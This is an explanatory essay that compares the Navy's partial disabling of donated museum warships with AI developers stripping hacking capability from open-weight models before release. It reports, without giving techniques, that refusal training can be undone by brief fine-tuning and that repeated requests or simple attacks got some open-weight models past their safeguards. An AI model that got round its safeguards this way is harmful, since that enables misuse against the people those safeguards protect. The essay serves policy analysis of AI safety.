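# Disabling donated navy ships as a model for removing dangerous capabilities from released AI models

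## What is being compared, and why?

The United States Navy gives some retired warships to museums. Defense Department rules first require a minimum of demilitarization, which means destroying or altering military equipment so it can no longer serve its military purpose. The museum may never move the ship under its own power. In what looks like a similar step, some developers of artificial intelligence try to remove a dangerous skill, such as breaking into computers, from a model before publishing it for anyone to download. In both cases, an owner disables a dangerous thing and then gives up custody of it. Safety then depends on how well the disabling holds and on what the new holder can and will undo.

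Ship donation is the much older practice. It began in 1948 with the battleship *Texas*, according to *Ship Donation*, a question-and-answer page from the Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which looks after the Navy's ships from construction to disposal. NAVSEA's October 2012 brochure, *Navy Donated Vessels*, lists 47 museum ships in 23 states, though today's total may differ somewhat. Twenty-one were submarines, including a captured German U-boat, and eight were battleships. The Navy says it donates vessels to preserve its history, educate the public and honor the people who built and sailed the ships. The transfer also costs the government nothing, because the donee (the state, local government or nonprofit that takes title to the ship) pays for everything afterward, including scrapping.

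Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, provided an AI counterpart to the disabled ships in October 2026. While training a model called Kimi K3.1 Pro, the company saw the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rise steadily, partly because the general training data included security material. Nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot removed security-related data from two stages of training for the version it would publish, then tested how well the model could write working attacks against recently disclosed flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that a version trained without the removal solved 90.5 percent of the tasks within three attempts, while the version for release solved 81.0 percent. The release version thus kept about nine-tenths of the measured capability, so it was not disabled in the way a donated warship is. Outsiders cannot check either figure, but a company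 has little reason to understate the effect of its own safety measure.

### What a developer publishes

A language model, the kind of system behind AI chatbots, consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that combines them with the user's text to compute a reply. Training sets the weights. A computer feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's guess at the next word with the real one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Each skill, such as chemistry or French, is spread across a great many weights that also serve other skills, so nobody can simply look up the weights for a dangerous skill and delete them.

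Most of the leading companies keep their weights on their own computers and sell access, so customers send text in and get text back. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and anyone with the right hardware can run and change them. The download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, offers 2.8 trillion weights and a few lines of code that load and start the model. At one byte each, the weights would take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running a model that size takes a cluster of specialized chips, which users can own or rent.

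Developers have good reasons to publish a model's weights. Hospitals, banks and governments can run an open-weight model without sending data to its maker, and the maker cannot alter their copy. Outside scientists can study it, including for safety research. Developers also have a commercial motive. Three days after unveiling an earlier model, Kimi K3, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, pointed out that once the weights are public, other organizations can host the model on their own machines.

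Anyone who holds the weights can also keep training them. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small amount of data. It makes the same kind of small corrections as the original training, but the original may take trillions of words and months of computing, while a modest fine-tuning run can finish within hours. A law firm might fine-tune a model on a few thousand of its own letters to make it write in the firm's style. Fine-tuning a model to undo a safeguard uses the same process with different data.

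Nor can the developer take the model back. A ship is one object at a known pier, and naval reserve officers inspect the donated ships every year. One donated ship has even come home: in 2004 the Intrepid museum in New York returned the destroyer *Edson* because pier repairs would have made its berth unusable for a long time, and in 2012 the Navy gave it to a museum in Michigan. A developer who regrets a release can delete the download page, but every copy already out there is complete, runs without any connection to the developer, and can spawn more copies. The maker of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair weak safeguards or withdraw the model altogether. Publication ends those options for good, as the UK government's AI Security Institute warned in July 2026 in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

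### Refusing is different from being unable

One common safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer trains a model to decline certain requests while the model keeps the underlying knowledge. Suppose a developer wanted a model without French, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous skill, and trained it to answer every request in French with an apology. The French would still be in the weights, as a ship's engines are still aboard when the engine room is locked. The model might well summarize a French letter if the request came in English. Fine-tuning it briefly on perhaps a hundred friendly French conversations would probably bring the language back in full, since those examples would only have to train away the apology. A model that had never seen French, or had really lost it, would be like a ship with an empty engine room. It would have to learn the vocabulary and grammar, which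 would take millions of words of French text.

Refusal training is often easy to reverse for someone with the weights, according to AISI, but an attacker may not need to reverse it. In the institute's tests, V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, occasionally declined a hacking task but complied after the testers repeated the request a few times. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports a worse result for GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same techniques failed against the safeguarded models of Anthropic, the American developer that published the study. Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in that contrast, but the British testers, who have no models to sell,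 also found open-weight safeguards easy to get past.

So a developer who wants a published model to be harmless in some respect has to remove the capability itself. That is harder, and unlearning, which tries to make a trained model lose chosen knowledge or skills, has had mixed results.

### How close open-weight models are to the frontier

This matters largely because the models that anyone can download are only a few months behind the best in the world. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap in days, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that scores old and new models on one scale. The gap is the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the open-weight model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. By December 3 it was 93 days behind,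 because the gap grows each day until a better open-weight model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

Lags like these are not new. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, trailed by 71 days at launch, and DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025, trailed by 130. But the models that arrive after the delay are now more capable. The research group Epoch AI, which uses a different index, finds a similar lag. Its *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Epoch AI notes that the four-month lag amounted to 8 points on its scale, roughly the step from OpenAI's GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. All these figures leave out models that companies have built but not released, so the lag behind the true frontier is probably longer, as Raschka acknowledges.

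The open-weight models are further behind on hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) compares models on a cybersecurity-only version of Epoch's index. GLM-5.3 scored highest among the open-weight models, with 160 points. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) compares that score with those of two closed models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had by then reached 171. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests, so a difference of one month in the estimated gap means little.

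In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute gave the models 70 short hacking tasks, from beginner to expert level, and had them attack simulated company networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time, matched closed models that were four months older on the short tasks and almost seven months older on the networks. The institute puts less weight on the network result because it has far fewer networks than tasks. One long network attack cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with closed models of similar skill.

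The newest measurement, dated December 8, 2026, covers Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model from which Moonshot had removed security data. AISI reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it did about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defenses. No open-weight model had reached that level before. Mythos 5 is an Anthropic model from June, so the lag has broadly held. Without a test of the untrimmed version on the same networks, nobody can say how much skill the removal took away, but the model plainly kept a great deal.

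A lag of this size gives defenders little more than some warning. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own, and gave access only to trusted defenders so that they could repair software first. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. About five months later, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 had made strong abilities of the same kind available to anyone who could download it. Epoch AI's index scores GLM-5.3 a little below Mythos Preview, at 160 against 165, which weakens the claim slightly but doesn't overturn it.

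Moonshot draws a different lesson from the lag. Maier reports that the company does not want open weights to advance the limit of hacking ability, and that it defends its release by arguing that closed models at least as capable had been public for three months or more. This argument has some force, but the developers of those closed models could monitor and ban users, whereas Moonshot can do neither to people who run a downloaded copy. The lag also limits what any single developer can achieve by removing a capability. If a rival releases a model with the same capability six months later, the removal has delayed public access by only six months. The Navy does not face this problem, because no rival is giving away working battleships.

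### Three meanings of "permanent"

Calling a disabled ship or model permanently safe can mean that nobody is able to restore it, that restoring it would take more money or effort than it is worth, or that restoring it is forbidden. People confuse these claims, but evidence for one may not support the others.

Physical permanence is the strictest kind of permanence. A ship cut up for scrap has it, but a museum ship with a sound hull does not, whatever has happened to its machinery, because a shipyard with enough money could fit new engines. Published weights are even further from it, because they are numbers in a file, the holder can overwrite any of them, and more training can restore what earlier training put in. Physical permanence is probably out of reach for a model that still works and can still be trained.

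The main barrier left inside the object itself is the resources needed to restore it. Economic permanence means that restoration is possible but takes more than it is worth to anyone likely to attempt it. For a model, those resources include money, computing, data and skill, and the total has to be high compared with what it takes to get the same capability some other way, such as downloading a different model. Refitting a second museum ship takes as much as refitting the first, but once someone restores a capability to a set of weights, they can post the result online for others to download. The resources required therefore have to deter the most capable and determined person who holds a copy, not just the typical user.

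Legal permanence depends on a prohibition. The Navy permits a museum to use its ship for static display, which NAVSEA defines to mean that the donee "will not activate or permit to be activated any system" in order to navigate the ship or move it under its own power. A museum could keep that promise even if the ship's engines still worked. Such a prohibition works if someone can see a breach and act on it, and the Navy knows who has each ship and where it is moored. A developer can write an equally strict rule into an open-weight model's license, but once copies have spread, it has no list of who holds them.

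## What does the Navy do to a ship's engines before a museum receives it?

The Navy mostly dries the engines out, coats them against rust and locks the propeller shaft. Its instructions for laying up machinery are largely meant to keep it usable. The Defense Department's rules for museum pieces call for more, but they are vague about what, if anything, must be done to a ship's engines. The rules do not require the Navy to permanently disable the engines of every museum ship, though it may have done so on particular ships.

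### From the fleet to the museum's pier

Each June the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's senior officer, reviews the fleet to decide which ships to decommission, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2006). The Navy may then hold a decommissioned ship in reserve in case of war, scrap it or offer it to a museum. It also transfers or sells some ships to friendly foreign navies, according to *Boats and Ships* by the Defense Logistics Agency (DLA), which disposes of surplus military equipment. The U.S. Navy donates only historically significant ships without nuclear power.

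Donation takes about two years. The Navy strikes the ship from the Naval Vessel Register, its official list of ships, and announces that the ship is available. Applicants then have 60 days to send a letter of intent and a summary, 12 months to produce financial and environmental plans, and 6 months to work out how they would tow, moor, maintain and exhibit the ship. The Navy initially holds the ship for two years, then reviews the applicants' progress every year and can send the ship for disposal.

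The Navy and the winning applicant must also sign separate agreements with the Environmental Protection Agency about PCBs, toxic chemicals once common in electrical equipment. Finally, the Secretary of the Navy approves the transfer, and the museum takes the ship "as is, where is," in NAVSEA's words. The museum gets whatever engines are aboard, and their condition depends largely on how the Navy laid the ship up and how long ago.

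### Laying up the engines

The instructions for conventionally powered ships are in NAVSEA's *Readiness and Care of Inactive Ships* (2005), a chapter of the Navy's technical manual. How much care the engines get depends on the Navy's plans for the ship. Ships in reserve may wait 20 years or more, so their crews follow a long preservation procedure meant to allow "comparatively rapid reactivation." Crews of ships awaiting disposal follow a shorter checklist, mainly to prevent fires and flooding.

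The Navy has to strike a ship from the register before donating it, and it generally prepares stricken ships for disposal, so a ship that goes straight from the fleet to a museum presumably gets the short checklist. Other museum ships spent years in reserve first and probably got the longer treatment. Many of them also left the fleet long before 2005, under earlier instructions. The manual is therefore good evidence of how the Navy treats engines in general, but weaker evidence of what it did to the engines of any one museum ship.

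On a steamship, boilers turn water into steam, the steam spins turbines, and reduction gears slow the rotation to suit the propeller. Once the ship is idle, damp is the main threat to this machinery. Before a reserve ship's final overhaul, the crew washes soot out of the boilers, then runs them for at least 100 hours at sea to dry the brickwork inside. After shutting the boilers down, they blow hot air through them and fill them with bags of drying agent, including twelve in the steam drum. Someone checks the humidity every seven days until dehumidifying machines take over.

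Workers cut into some boilers to find faults. They may take out blocks of tubes to look for corrosion, and in some designs they remove the brick floor and leave it out until the ship returns to service. A boiler in that state needs repairs before anyone can use it, but NAVSEA wants a report listing every repair that reactivation would require.

Dry air also protects the parts of the turbines that carry steam. To protect the parts that carry oil, the crew pumps a rust-preventing compound through the lubrication system while slowly turning the machinery, so that the compound reaches every surface. Some turbines have carbon rings that stop steam from leaking along the shaft. The crew removes these rings, wraps and boxes them, and stores them next to the turbine with tags recording where each one belongs.

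Diesel engines get similar treatment. The crew drains the fuel, oil and water, spreads preservative through the engine and seals the openings. A tag on the engine has the date, a warning not to turn the engine over until people are ready to use it, and a reference to the instructions for starting it again.

Locking the propeller shaft is the step that comes closest to disabling the ship. NAVSEA calls the device a "permanent shaft lock," but it is a half-inch steel plate held on by bolts. Workers attach it to a coupling on the shaft with three of the coupling's own bolts, and to the ship's frames with four one-inch bolts. The lock is meant to prevent the shaft from turning by accident, as it might under tow. A sign at the throttle warns that the shaft is locked and lists the compartment where the lock is. Anyone with access to that compartment and the right tools could remove the lock.

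A steam plant also needs seawater to cool used steam back into water. The crew closes the openings below the waterline with steel plates, and workers in a dry dock sometimes weld covers over them from outside. NAVSEA may also order welded covers for aircraft carriers that it is keeping for wartime use, so a ship with these covers may still be meant to return to service. The crew paints the inside plates yellow, numbers them and lists where each one is. If they remove a piece of pipe to fit a plate, they tie it nearby with wire.

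These steps can be reversed with some care, at least on a ship that the Navy has preserved well. The manual includes procedures for cleaning preservative out of the turbines, flushing and refilling the lubrication system, boiling out the boilers and starting the diesels. Divers can remove the seals around the shaft bearings. The crew also leaves unclassified technical manuals, drawings and machinery records aboard if they might help someone reactivate the ship.

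The short checklist for disposal is harder on the machinery. The crew drains the boilers and leaves them open, empties the fuel and oil tanks, takes out most of the batteries, and locks the shaft and rudder. Caretakers then normally do only what is needed to prevent fire and flooding. Without dry air or regular care, steel machinery will probably rust. Even so, the ship's captain has to certify that nobody has removed installed equipment or spares without permission.

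Neglect therefore probably does more to keep an old museum ship from sailing again than anything the Navy deliberately does to its engines. Decades of corrosion could make a steam plant very expensive to restore, but nobody designed the corrosion as a safeguard, and its extent varies with the climate, the maintenance and the museum's budget. A museum that looks after its engine room well, as it should, may even make the ship easier to restore.

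Under the Navy's general instructions, a newly laid-up ship is much closer to one with a locked engine room than to one with an empty engine room. It is therefore more like an AI model that only refuses dangerous requests than one that has lost the ability to carry them out.

### What demilitarization means

Demilitarizing a ship is separate from laying it up. The Department of Defense's current manual, *Defense Demilitarization* (2022), defines demilitarization as "eliminating the functional capabilities and inherent military design features" of military property. This can mean removing and destroying a few critical features, or cutting, crushing, shredding, melting or burning the whole thing. The department wants to stop anyone from using the property for its original purpose and to keep its design from helping an enemy.

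A technically qualified person who did or watched the work must also sign a certificate, and a government employee must verify it. Signing a false certificate is a felony. The manual does not apply to software, but AI developers could borrow its definition.

The Department of Defense gives each item a code that sets how much destruction it needs. For code D, workers destroy the item and its components so that nobody can repair them. For code C, they remove or destroy only the "key points." *Defense Demilitarization* (2011), a manual that the department canceled in 2022, describes these as parts that the equipment needs to work as designed and that nobody could feasibly repair, replace, improvise or buy. Code A items need no destruction.

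DLA's *Defense Demilitarization Procedural Guidance* (2022) shows what thorough destruction involves in its instructions for a firearm's receiver, the frame that holds the working parts. Workers should destroy it beyond repair by melting, crushing or shredding it, or by cutting right through it. If they use a torch, they should make at least two cuts, each removing half an inch of metal.

An AI model has no obvious key points, because its skills share the same weights. Key points would be useful to a developer, who could destroy one small part of the model and leave the rest alone.

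The 2011 manual listed a warship's key points as its weapons, its hull and anything that the Naval Sea Systems Command chose to add, but did not mention engines. Workers had to cut the armor of gun turrets into at least four pieces and make two cuts in each of the rings on which the turrets turn. The manual did cover engines in other equipment. Workers had to cut up part of a jet engine's turbine wheel and sever its shaft, and the key points of military vehicles included specially designed engines and transmissions. The most likely reason for leaving out a warship's engines is that they hardly matter once someone has cut up the hull around them.

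That reasoning doesn't apply to a museum ship, because the hull stays whole. The Department of Defense requires only limited demilitarization for items that go to approved museums, which must make the item safe to display and "unserviceable" while preserving its historical value. The donating service writes the instructions, and the rest of the demilitarization happens only after the museum has finished with the item.

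The Navy describes its own practice, which it calls minimum demilitarization, in much the same way. According to NAVSEA, the process makes the ship unserviceable "in the interest of public safety" with little effect on its appearance. NAVSEA's page still cites a 1991 manual that the department canceled years ago, but the later rules for museums are similar, so the outdated reference probably makes little difference.

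It is much less clear when a ship counts as unserviceable. A battleship could qualify because its guns cannot fire, its shaft cannot turn, or nobody has maintained its boilers for forty years. The emphasis on public safety suggests that the main concern was live weapons and injuries to visitors. Crews already remove all ammunition, missiles and small arms when they prepare a ship for storage. The Navy writes the instructions for the ships it donates, so it could also decide to wreck a particular ship's engines, but neither the 2011 manual nor the 2022 one contains a general requirement to do so.

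### Destruction postponed

Fully demilitarizing a warship means scrapping it. When a museum takes a ship, that "complete destruction, usually by dismantling, is postponed," according to NAVSEA. The museum must get the Navy's consent before transferring or disposing of the ship, so the Navy can make sure someone eventually demilitarizes it properly.

A museum ship is a warship whose destruction the Navy has postponed, possibly for many decades. Until then, it stays where it is partly because of the condition of its machinery and partly because the museum has promised not to move it under its own power. The Navy can accept incomplete disablement because it expects the ship to be destroyed eventually.

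A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot plan on a second stage like that, because it cannot recall the copies. It has to finish removing capabilities before release.

### Could a laid-up warship sail again?

In the 1980s, the Navy returned all four Iowa-class battleships to service, decades after they were first commissioned during the Second World War. *New Jersey* returned in 1982, *Iowa* in 1984, *Missouri* in 1986 after 31 years out of commission, and *Wisconsin* in 1988 after 30. Each return required a shipyard and cost hundreds of millions of dollars, including the cost of new missiles and electronics. All four went back to sea with their original steam engines.

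However, the Navy still owned these ships and had kept them in reserve for possible reuse. Their return to service is strong evidence that a steam plant can survive decades of careful storage, but weaker evidence that one would survive as long on a museum ship, whose owner has less money and no reason to keep the boilers fit for steam. The four battleships have since become museums, under contracts that differ from ship to ship.

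To get the Iowas running, the Navy reportedly also took engine-room parts from older battleships that were already museums, including *North Carolina*, *Massachusetts* and *Alabama*, because replacements for 1940s machinery were scarce. If those accounts are right, the museum ships still had usable engine parts about twenty years after the Navy gave them away, so the Navy can hardly have destroyed all their machinery before the handover. Taking the parts also left those engine rooms less complete, though the Navy wasn't trying to disable the ships.

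Another federal agency, the Department of Transportation's Maritime Administration, has asked some recipients to get their ships working again. It keeps a reserve fleet made up largely of cargo ships and other vessels of merchant design, and has run its own donation program for obsolete ships since 2004. As of 2020, it required recipients to restore a ship's appearance and "in some cases operational capacity." Recipients could use the ship as a museum or memorial, or for humanitarian missions, and humanitarian missions would usually require a ship that can move.

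The recipient of an old merchant steamer may have to restore it to working order, while the recipient of an old warship may not sail it at all. The two kinds of ship run on much the same machinery, so engineering alone cannot explain the difference, and the Navy's ban looks like a policy choice. The government may object more to a privately operated battleship than to a privately operated freighter. Cost and safety may also matter, since warships need large crews and a breakdown at sea could be dangerous.

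How thoroughly a capability needs to be disabled depends on the purpose. A bolted shaft, a promise and the enormous cost of running the ship may be enough to keep an old warship out of use. An AI developer worried about hacking has to consider people who strongly want to use the missing capability and may be able to restore it without an industrial facility like a shipyard.

### What differs from ship to ship

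General rules can't establish the condition of a particular museum ship. NAVSEA's office for inactive ships issues a tailored plan for each ship, and that plan overrides the general manual. The Navy may authorize people to remove equipment before the ship leaves service. Workers may remove a submarine's propeller, though under the manual they store it on the submarine's deck. A museum may later make its own changes, for example to let visitors into the engine room.

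To find out whether a particular destroyer could ever steam again, someone would need its inactivation plan, the Navy's forms recording each removal, and an engineer's survey of the boilers, turbines, gears and shafts. A severed shaft or an empty engine room would be evidence that the Navy had physically disabled the ship, but a locked shaft or a rusty boiler would not, though the rusty boiler may well be the bigger obstacle to getting it running.

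## What binds the museum after the transfer, and who pays?

The museum is bound mainly by its contract with the Navy. Federal law lets the Navy give ships away and keeps later costs off the Defense Department, but it has no provision on engines. Each museum promises the Navy that it won't sail the ship, and if it breaks that promise, the Navy's main remedy is to take the ship back. The museum pays for almost everything while it has money. When it runs out, taxpayers have tended to pay through other channels.

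### What Congress requires

Section 8676 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Vessels stricken from Naval Vessel Register*, sets the basic terms. The Secretary of the Navy may give a captured ship, or one struck from the Navy's register, to a state, a local government or a tax-exempt nonprofit for public display in the United States. The government is not liable for injuries or damage aboard the ship. The Defense Department must not bear any cost of the transfer, repairs, maintenance or final disposal, including demilitarization of any military equipment still aboard.

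Congress rewrote much of this law in December 2013. The older version did not limit the recipient to museum use, but it did require the recipient to agree to keep the ship in a condition satisfactory to the Secretary. The amendments added a museum-use limit and removed the upkeep requirement. They also extended the ban on costs from the transfer to upkeep and disposal, but the ban now protects only the Defense Department rather than the United States as a whole. In 2015 Congress dropped a requirement for advance notice of each transfer, and in 2018 it renumbered the section from 7306 to 8676.

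A museum's duties to keep its ship at the pier and in good condition therefore come mainly from what it signs.

### What the museum signs

NAVSEA's *Ship Museum Transfer Donation Contract* is a sample with blanks for the ship's and donee's names. It cites the statute as section 7306 and refers to the old notice to Congress, so the Navy evidently drafted it before the 2013 amendments. Most museum ships were also transferred before then, so the sample is probably a better guide to their terms than the current statute.

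Clause 2(e) bans sailing the ship, in almost the same words as the Navy's definition of static display. It prohibits using the ship for that purpose but doesn't restrict the machinery itself, so a museum could turn an engine slowly to keep its parts from seizing, or run a generator to light the exhibits, without breaking the clause. The museum must also keep the ship at a permanent location and get written approval before significantly changing how it moors, tows or operates the ship.

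Clause 9 works against disablement by requiring the donee to keep the ship's machinery in good repair at its own expense. A museum must therefore maintain engines that it may never use to move the ship. This requirement makes sense for preserving a historic object, but would make much less sense if the Navy's main aim were to ensure that nobody could ever run the engines again.

The Navy may inspect the ship every year, or more often if it sees a need. In practice, the museum inspects the ship first and naval reservists then come aboard to check, according to NAVSEA's *Navy Ship Donation Program Manual* (2009). The Navy sends the museum a report, and the museum must reply with a plan for fixing any problems. The manual introduced a checklist that focuses on the ship's physical condition, especially the hull. This focus makes sense because a museum ship is far more likely to leak than to be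 taken away, and its absence would be obvious without an inspection.

Under clause 2(m), a museum needs the Navy's consent before parting with its ship, any part of the ship, or any interest in it. Any new owner or manager must accept the same contract. The museum may not use the ship as security for a loan, and if the museum goes bankrupt, the contract may not pass to its creditors. These terms are meant to keep the ship from reaching someone who hasn't agreed to the contract. Bankruptcy courts can override some private restrictions of this kind, so the bankruptcy term may not always be enforceable.

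The donee must also indemnify the government, meaning it covers the government's losses and legal costs if someone sues over an injury, property damage or pollution connected with the ship. Because the donee may be unable to pay, the insurance clause matters more. The donee must insure the ship during any tow and at its berth, in amounts the two sides negotiate. The liability policy must also cover the government, and the insurer must give the Navy 30 days' notice before canceling.

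If the museum breaks the contract, the Navy can send a registered letter listing the violations. The museum then has 90 days to correct them, or to start any repairs that will take longer. After that the Navy may end the contract, take the ship along with any improvements the museum has made, and charge the museum for returning it. The Navy can act immediately if the ship becomes a danger or the insurance lapses.

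The Navy has little reason to want the ship back, though this power is strong on paper. In a 2006 Federal Register notice, it described keeping ships after striking them as "neither cost effective nor consistent with the Navy's mission." A museum in default has usually run short of money, so the Navy would take on an old ship in poor repair from an owner who probably couldn't pay for its return. Both sides know this, which must weaken the threat.

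### The Navy can ask for the ship back

Title to the ship can return to the government, which is called reversion, even if the museum has done nothing wrong. Under clause 8(a), the government may ask for the ship if the President declares a national emergency, and title normally reverts as soon as the government asks. The clause cites section 1621 of title 40 of the U.S. Code, apparently a slip for title 50, which contains the National Emergencies Act. Presidents have declared dozens of emergencies under that act, many of them to impose economic sanctions, so the legal condition is not hard to meet. In practice, reversion would depend on whether the Navy had any use for the ship.

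It had apparently never used this power when NAVSEA wrote its question-and-answer page, some time after May 2012. Only one donated ship, the destroyer *Edson*, had physically returned to the Navy by then, and the museum had requested the return.

The Navy may want parts more than whole ships. In the 1980s, it reportedly took engine-room parts from museum battleships. The sample contract lets the Navy remove equipment the fleet needs if the donee agrees, but the Navy must try to replace anything whose loss would spoil the display. Under the stricter 2009 manual, Congress or the Navy's leaders can require an applicant to agree in advance to return the ship in a national emergency or let the Navy take critical parts without paying for them.

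The ban on sailing therefore binds the museum but not the Navy. A ship is permanently disabled in the strict sense only if nobody can restore it, but the Navy, which laid up the machinery, has kept a legal right to the ship and its parts. That right also gives the Navy a reason not to wreck the engines, though a change of policy could remove that reason. An AI developer that releases a model is in the opposite position, because strangers gain the ability to restore the capabilities it removed.

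### How the battleship contracts differ

Actual donation contracts vary. Battleship Iowa, the Los Angeles museum that owns *Iowa*, has compared its contract with those of the other three Iowa-class ships. The museum wants to run its machinery, which gives it some incentive to read the contracts permissively, but it has seen at least eight donation contracts and quotes from one.

*Iowa*'s contract lets the museum activate systems for cosmetic display, safety or maintenance. The museum relied on this when it turned one of the ship's gun turrets to load projectiles for display, without asking the Navy first. The museum sums up the remaining restriction as "no joyrides." *Iowa* may also use its galleys to serve food. The sample contract forbids this, and as far as the museum knows, none of *Iowa*'s sister ships may do it.

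*Missouri*'s owner must keep the hull and machinery in good repair and "in an efficient operating condition." The Navy has probably never expected the museum to keep the boilers ready for steam, but nobody would choose that wording to guarantee that a ship could never sail again.

*Wisconsin*'s owner may make significant changes only if a shipyard could reverse them in three days. This presumably bars the museum from making the ship physically unable to sail by cutting through a propeller shaft or removing a boiler.

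More oddly, *New Jersey*'s contract lets the museum sell the ship's teak decking. These terms look like they came from four separate negotiations, without a common standard for how disabled a battleship should be. But the Iowa museum reports that every contract it has seen lets the Navy take the ship back in a national emergency or for a similar national need.

### Who gets a ship

The Navy has more control over a museum before the transfer than after it. Before 2009, applicants submitted everything at once, and NAVSEA found none of the applications fully satisfactory on the first attempt. The Navy paid to store the ships in the meantime. The 2009 manual divided the application into three phases so the Navy could turn away weak applicants sooner.

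The first phase tests whether the applicant understands what it is asking for. In a letter, the applicant must name a berth, show that the berth's owner intends to make it available, and promise to use the ship only as a static display and to pay every cost, including dismantling the ship in the United States. It must also send rough estimates of the start-up, annual and dismantling costs. Dismantling might come early if the museum goes bankrupt.

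The second phase is mainly about money. An independent consultant must study whether enough people would visit. The applicant needs what the Navy calls firm financing for the start-up costs and the first five years of operation, such as cash in the bank, approved loans and grants, or written pledges. It must show that the museum will support itself within five years of opening. It must also show that it has plans and resources to dry-dock the ship, and to dispose of it if the museum fails. A separate environmental plan covers issues ranging from dredging to endangered species.

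In the third phase, a registered engineer designs a mooring that can hold the ship in a roughly once-in-a-century storm. The applicant has to plan the tow, set a dry-docking schedule, identify dry docks that are big enough, and arrange for a professional curator. If several applicants qualify, the Navy picks the best. If nobody applies, it disposes of the ship.

Almost all of this screening tests whether the applicant can afford the ship and keep it afloat. The Navy requires only a signed statement that the applicant won't try to sail it. That is reasonable for warships, because a poor and disorganized owner is the most likely source of trouble. For a model that could help people break into computers, the most worrying recipients are skilled and well funded, and they would do well in a screening like the Navy's. A developer that publishes weights for anyone to download doesn't screen recipients.

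The Navy asks for evidence that the museum will be financially stable in the long term, but it judges that evidence before the transfer, and the biggest bills may come decades later. The sample contract requires the museum to pay those bills but doesn't require it to set money aside for them.

### What the museum takes on

The first costs are for towing, insurance, surveys for toxic materials, and work on the pier, often including dredging to deepen the berth. Once the museum opens, it has to pay its staff, paint the ship, and run dehumidifiers and a system that uses a weak electric current to slow hull corrosion. Later costs include periodically taking the ship out of the water to repair and repaint the hull and, finally, dismantling it.

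The battleship *New Jersey* went into dry dock in 2024 at a cost of $10 million, according to The Maritime Executive's *Famous Museum Ship USS New Jersey Gets $24M in Upgrades*. Just over 80,000 people visit the ship each year, so each would have had to pay about $125 to cover the dry-docking in a single year. The state's economic development authority is now putting $24 million into the site, backed by up to $20 million in tax credits. Only about $6 million of this is for the ship. The largest share, $9.5 million, is for a visitor center, and $5.5 million is for parking.

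*New Jersey* is a famous ship with a state government behind it, but smaller museums may put off expensive work for a long time. Yatooma (2026) reported in *USS Silversides submarine departs Muskegon for first dry dock preservation* that the submarine *Silversides* left Muskegon, Michigan, in July 2026 for its first full dry-dock preservation in more than 50 years. According to the Iowa museum, the Navy's contracts allow such delays because they require a museum to keep its ship fit to be towed to a dry dock, possibly a thousand miles away, but set no deadline for taking it there.

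These costs help keep a museum ship where it is, because a museum that struggles to pay for painting the hull is not going to refit a steam plant and hire a crew. But a copy of a model's weights costs almost nothing to store, so the expense of ownership would not discourage anyone from keeping or changing it.

### When the costs come back

The aircraft carrier *Yorktown* shows how a cost the Navy passed on can return to the federal government. South Carolina took the ship in 1975 "as is" and "without warranty," according to the South Carolina Office of Resilience, in *Governor Henry McMaster and SCOR Announce Start of Final Phase* (2025). The Navy had no strict decommissioning procedures at the time, and it left fuel, oil and contaminated water in the ship's tanks. The risk of a spill grew as the hull corroded in Charleston Harbor for almost fifty years.

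The South Carolina Governor's Office, in *Gov. Henry McMaster Issues Executive Order to Remove Toxic Waste* (2022), cites a 2013 study that estimated a complete cleanup would cost no more than $4.4 million. The state did not order the work until 2022. By the time crews finished in 2025, they had removed about 2 million gallons of liquid, and divers had patched 35 holes in the hull. The work cost $31.6 million, according to Holdman's *South Carolina Completes $31.6M Environmental Cleanup of USS Yorktown*. That is about seven times the 2013 estimate, for only slightly more liquid. Inflation accounts for a small part of the increase, and the crews also removed asbestos, but the original estimate was probably much too low.

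South Carolina used federal pandemic relief funds for the cleanup, so federal taxpayers paid for work that the Navy had saved money by skipping half a century earlier, in 1975. They probably paid far more than it would have cost to empty the tanks before the handover. The current statute would allow this to happen again, because it protects only the Defense Department's budget. The Navy does appear to have learned from cases like this, since Holdman reports in *SC removing 1.6 million gallons of oil, contaminants from USS Yorktown* that it would now remove the fuel before giving a ship away.

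*Edson*'s return was a milder failure. The Navy presumably paid to store the destroyer for the eight years between its return and its second donation, although donation is meant to end such costs. But *Edson* also shows the value of an owner of last resort. When the first museum could no longer berth the ship, the Navy took it back and eventually donated it again.

In both cases a burden the Navy had handed over came back to the government, though neither ship sailed again under its own power. Making the museum pay has saved the Navy a good deal of money but has been less successful at saving public money, and it does not ensure that the museum will take good care of the ship.

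### Two patrol boats

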